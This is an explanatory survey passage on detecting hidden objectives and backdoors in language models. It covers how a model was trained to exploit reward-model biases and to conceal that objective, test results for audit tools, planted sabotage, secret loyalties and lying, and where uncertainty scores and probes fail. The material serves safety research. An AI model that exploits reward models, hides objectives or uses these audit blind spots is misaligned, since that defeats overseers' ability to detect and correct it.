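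The network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mostly because it could no longer benefit from telling two hospitals apart. It did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai. Indiana also had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true figure there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

Networks for detecting COVID-19 later had similar problems. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found high accuracy on images from familiar sources but poor accuracy on others, and suggested that networks could pick up differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. Staying within one institution may not prevent the problem. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a network's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients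 from the same institution.

Zech and colleagues did not test uncertainty scores. On images from the two training hospitals combined, the network's probabilities could have been well calibrated, because the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia in that data. Networks trained at one of these hospitals were badly calibrated at the other, so a calibration check on outside images would have shown a problem, but not that the network recognised hospitals.

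### Training a model to please its reward model

The X-ray network picked up its shortcut by accident. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a language model an objective and trained it to keep that objective secret. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are separate networks that score a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human judgement. If a reward model has a flaw, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation, the language model can learn to exploit it.

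Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They followed the same three stages, with some changes to the method:

1. They trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited more of these biases. They left five biases out of this stage, as Marks and colleagues had done.
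3. They had another model try to extract a confession, and trained the model to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

The finished model also exploited the biases left out of the second stage. It had therefore learned something more general than a set of separate behaviours, although the first-stage training text had described all of the biases. After the third stage, the model almost never revealed its hidden objective.

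The model's answers were fluent but slightly odd. In one published exchange, it remarks that July has 31.0 days and then denies having a hidden agenda. Someone who reads enough answers could notice the needless decimals, the film recommendations and the reminders to vote, but would find it much harder to guess that they have the same cause.

### What the four teams could use

In the original audit, three teams had the model's weights and training data, and a fourth could only send it prompts. Only the first three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts.

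This result doesn't show how much the autoencoder features contributed, because the teams with the weights also had the training data. The training documents described the biases openly, so a team could have found the answer by searching them, without examining the model's activations.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the solution. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents did so in 42%. Features and training-data search were both key to success. In one run, the features led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by prompting the model. The agents may succeed less often on other models, since the researchers also used this task to develop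 the agents.

In the public replication, the researchers used a standard autoencoder, which had not been trained on the invented documents, to examine the 20 features that were most active just before the model answered. One of these features was active when the model quoted a country's population, added decimals or recommended a film. It was also active on the training documents. The feature connects habits that seem unrelated in the answers and suggests that they came from those documents.

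But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so its label would not have revealed the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an audit team. They report only when the feature is active, not what happens if someone switches it off, so they have not shown that it helps cause the habits.

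### Auditing tools compared on 56 models

Comparing auditing tools requires more than one model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

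| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words were supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only prompted the model and collected what it wrote. In the second and third rows, another model generated the prompts, and without it the same techniques were no better than chat. Steering did harm because the steered models often generated confessions to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

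Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. One model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 of 16 with autoencoder features and 15 of 16 with text continuation. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agents had no access to training data, so the comparison does not show whether features or data are more useful.

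Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Among the models trained on conversations, those with the stronger concealment training were the hardest to audit. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A newer tool is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour when asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained these weights on many models with known behaviours. Audits of the *AuditBench* models succeeded 59% of the time with the weights added, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The *AuditBench* paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the advantage may be small. The public replication of the hidden-objective model reported 16 of the 52 biases with the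 weights and only two without them. It never mentioned the objective behind the biases.

People can still find things that automated audits miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor had two hours to examine five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. With transcripts from an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these barely changed the averages over about 2,100 transcripts.

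These studies suggest that people can discover hidden behaviour without looking inside a model. They don't support using uncertainty scores to do it, because the successful auditors read what the models wrote, and an entropy score discards that content. A model that is 95% sure it should recommend a film gets the same score whether the user asked for a recommendation or the model is trying to get a higher rating from a reward model.

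### Two networks with the same outputs

The general argument against output-level measures takes only a few lines. Let p(y | x) be the probability a network gives to output y for input x. An output-level measure is some function g of that distribution:

U(x) = g(p(· | x))

If networks A and B produce the same distribution for every tested input x, g returns the same score for both on those inputs. This holds for any g, so a better formula would not distinguish the two networks.

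Suppose network A predicts pneumonia from the lungs in an X-ray, while network B predicts it by identifying the hospital. If both give a patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, the entropy is 0.47 bits for each, even though only network A used signs of the disease. Likewise, two language models with the same distribution over answers have the same semantic entropy, apart from chance variation in sampling. Asking the models how sure they are adds another input, so their stated confidence is the same only if they also match on that question.

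Such tests can also fail when models behave differently. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) cites a 2022 proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by anyone who sees only a network's inputs and outputs. A network with such a backdoor behaves differently from one without it on some inputs, but an auditor has no feasible way to find those inputs.

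The argument applies equally to every method that relies on outputs, including reading the answers. Yet reading answers worked in more than half of the audits with the best *AuditBench* tools, because a model with a hidden behaviour usually responds differently from a normal one to some prompts that people can find. For most real models, then, the more serious weakness of uncertainty scores is probably that they discard the content of the answers, not that outputs could be identical.

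### Ensembles, shifted inputs and further training

The argument does not apply directly to uncertainty measures that use more than one output distribution. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network several times with random neurons switched off, so the result depends partly on the network's internal workings. Suppose network A gives pneumonia a probability of 90% in every run, while network B gives 80% in half its runs and 100% in the other half. Both average 90%, but model uncertainty is zero for A and 0.11 bits for B. The score distinguishes the two networks but doesn't show that B relies on the hospital.

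The members of a deep ensemble may all learn to recognise the hospital if they are trained on the same X-rays. Similarly, several language models trained with the same hidden-objective procedure would probably all have the objective. An ensemble is more likely to expose a shortcut if its members were trained on different data.

Auditors can get some of this benefit by comparing a model with the version it was trained from. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one method that examines how the weights changed and another that amplifies the differences between the two models' logits. The second method uses only outputs, but it measures how training changed the model rather than how unsure the model is.

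Unfamiliar inputs can also reveal differences between networks that agree on familiar ones, as the X-rays from Indiana did for the pneumonia networks. But someone has to choose the right inputs, and a hidden trigger may be a phrase that nobody thinks to try.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers, which avoided the need for a trigger. One model, for example, left out obvious safety warnings in those cases. Each model had a control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, produced the bad behaviour about equally often in the five models and their controls.

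The researchers then trained all ten models on blatant examples of the behaviour, allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. In each of the five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster than its control. This limited training revealed a difference that had not appeared on the prompts tested.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The researchers divided the score for each behaviour after limited training by its score after unrestricted training. With 5% of the trainable weights, this ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in this model.

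Auditors still have to decide which behaviour to test for. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit. A positive result shows that a model is disposed towards a behaviour, but does not identify which parts of the network are responsible.

### Uncertainty scores on models trained to give false answers

No study appears to have applied entropy, semantic entropy or ensemble disagreement to the hidden-objective model, its replication or the *AuditBench* models. The claim that these measures would miss the objective is therefore based on argument and on experiments with other kinds of deceptive model.

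The closest test is *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), which asked models how likely their answers were to be true and how firmly they could defend them. When Qwen3-32B misled people in scenarios that put it under pressure, it often rated its own answer as unlikely to be true. This rating detected deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.864 on two sets of scenarios, better than average token probability did. A confidence score can therefore reveal some kinds of deception.

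It failed on a version of Qwen2.5 72B with a backdoor. This model answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contained a woman's name, when it usually answered incorrectly. On average, it rated those wrong answers 87% likely to be true. The AUROCs for its two ratings and for token probability were all between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. As with the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, the score did not identify the wrong answers.

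Other backdoors are easy to detect because the model is too confident. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors that make a model write one fixed text, such as a command that downloads malicious software. If that text is the answer in 10% of 10,000 training examples, a model that goes through the data three times is trained on the text 3,000 times, but on each normal example only three times. It then reproduces the text with almost total certainty. ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 99%. In most tests, it caught nearly all the triggered answers with very few false alarms.

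ConfGuard works only after someone has triggered the backdoor, but BAIT, a method described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), does not need the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden text and looks for continuations with unusually high probabilities. The team that developed BAIT won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds.

Both methods use output probabilities successfully, and BAIT can also recover the hidden text. But they depend on the model repeating the same words. The hidden-objective model adds a film recommendation to one answer and a decimal to another, so both methods would probably miss it.

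Access to a model's activations does not guarantee that a detector will catch its lies. *Confidently Deceptive* cites *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) as evidence that detectors based on activations and detectors based on output probabilities both perform much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probe in that study had a median AUROC of 0.75 on lies by seven models with hidden goals.

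### Planted behaviours and knowing where to look

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour so that they had a known answer to judge the audits against. Planting it may have made the audits easier. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations. An objective that develops gradually over ordinary training could be spread more widely and be harder to find.

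The auditors also knew there was something to find. Auditors of an ordinary model usually do not know this, and their audit may fail if nobody asks about the right subject. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), prompting could not expose models with a secret loyalty unless the auditor knew whom they were loyal to. Even then, automated scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from normal ones.

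Researchers who study features face a similar difficulty. In the public replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew the biases, so they could recognise a feature that was active whenever the model exploited one of them. A team without that knowledge would have had 20 candidate features to interpret, assuming it had looked at the right token.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a partial solution. They train a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. If the two models still differ greatly on other prompts, that suggests unusual behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, and prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also produce a large difference. But some of the test prompts must be reasonably close to the trigger, and the auditor must still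 work out what the difference means.

A feature connected with a hidden behaviour may not explain it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to another language. Autoencoder features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off those in the attention blocks and MLPs rarely prevented the language change, while switching off features in the residual stream could. Someone who had tested only how well the features detected the trigger could easily have chosen the wrong ones as the cause.
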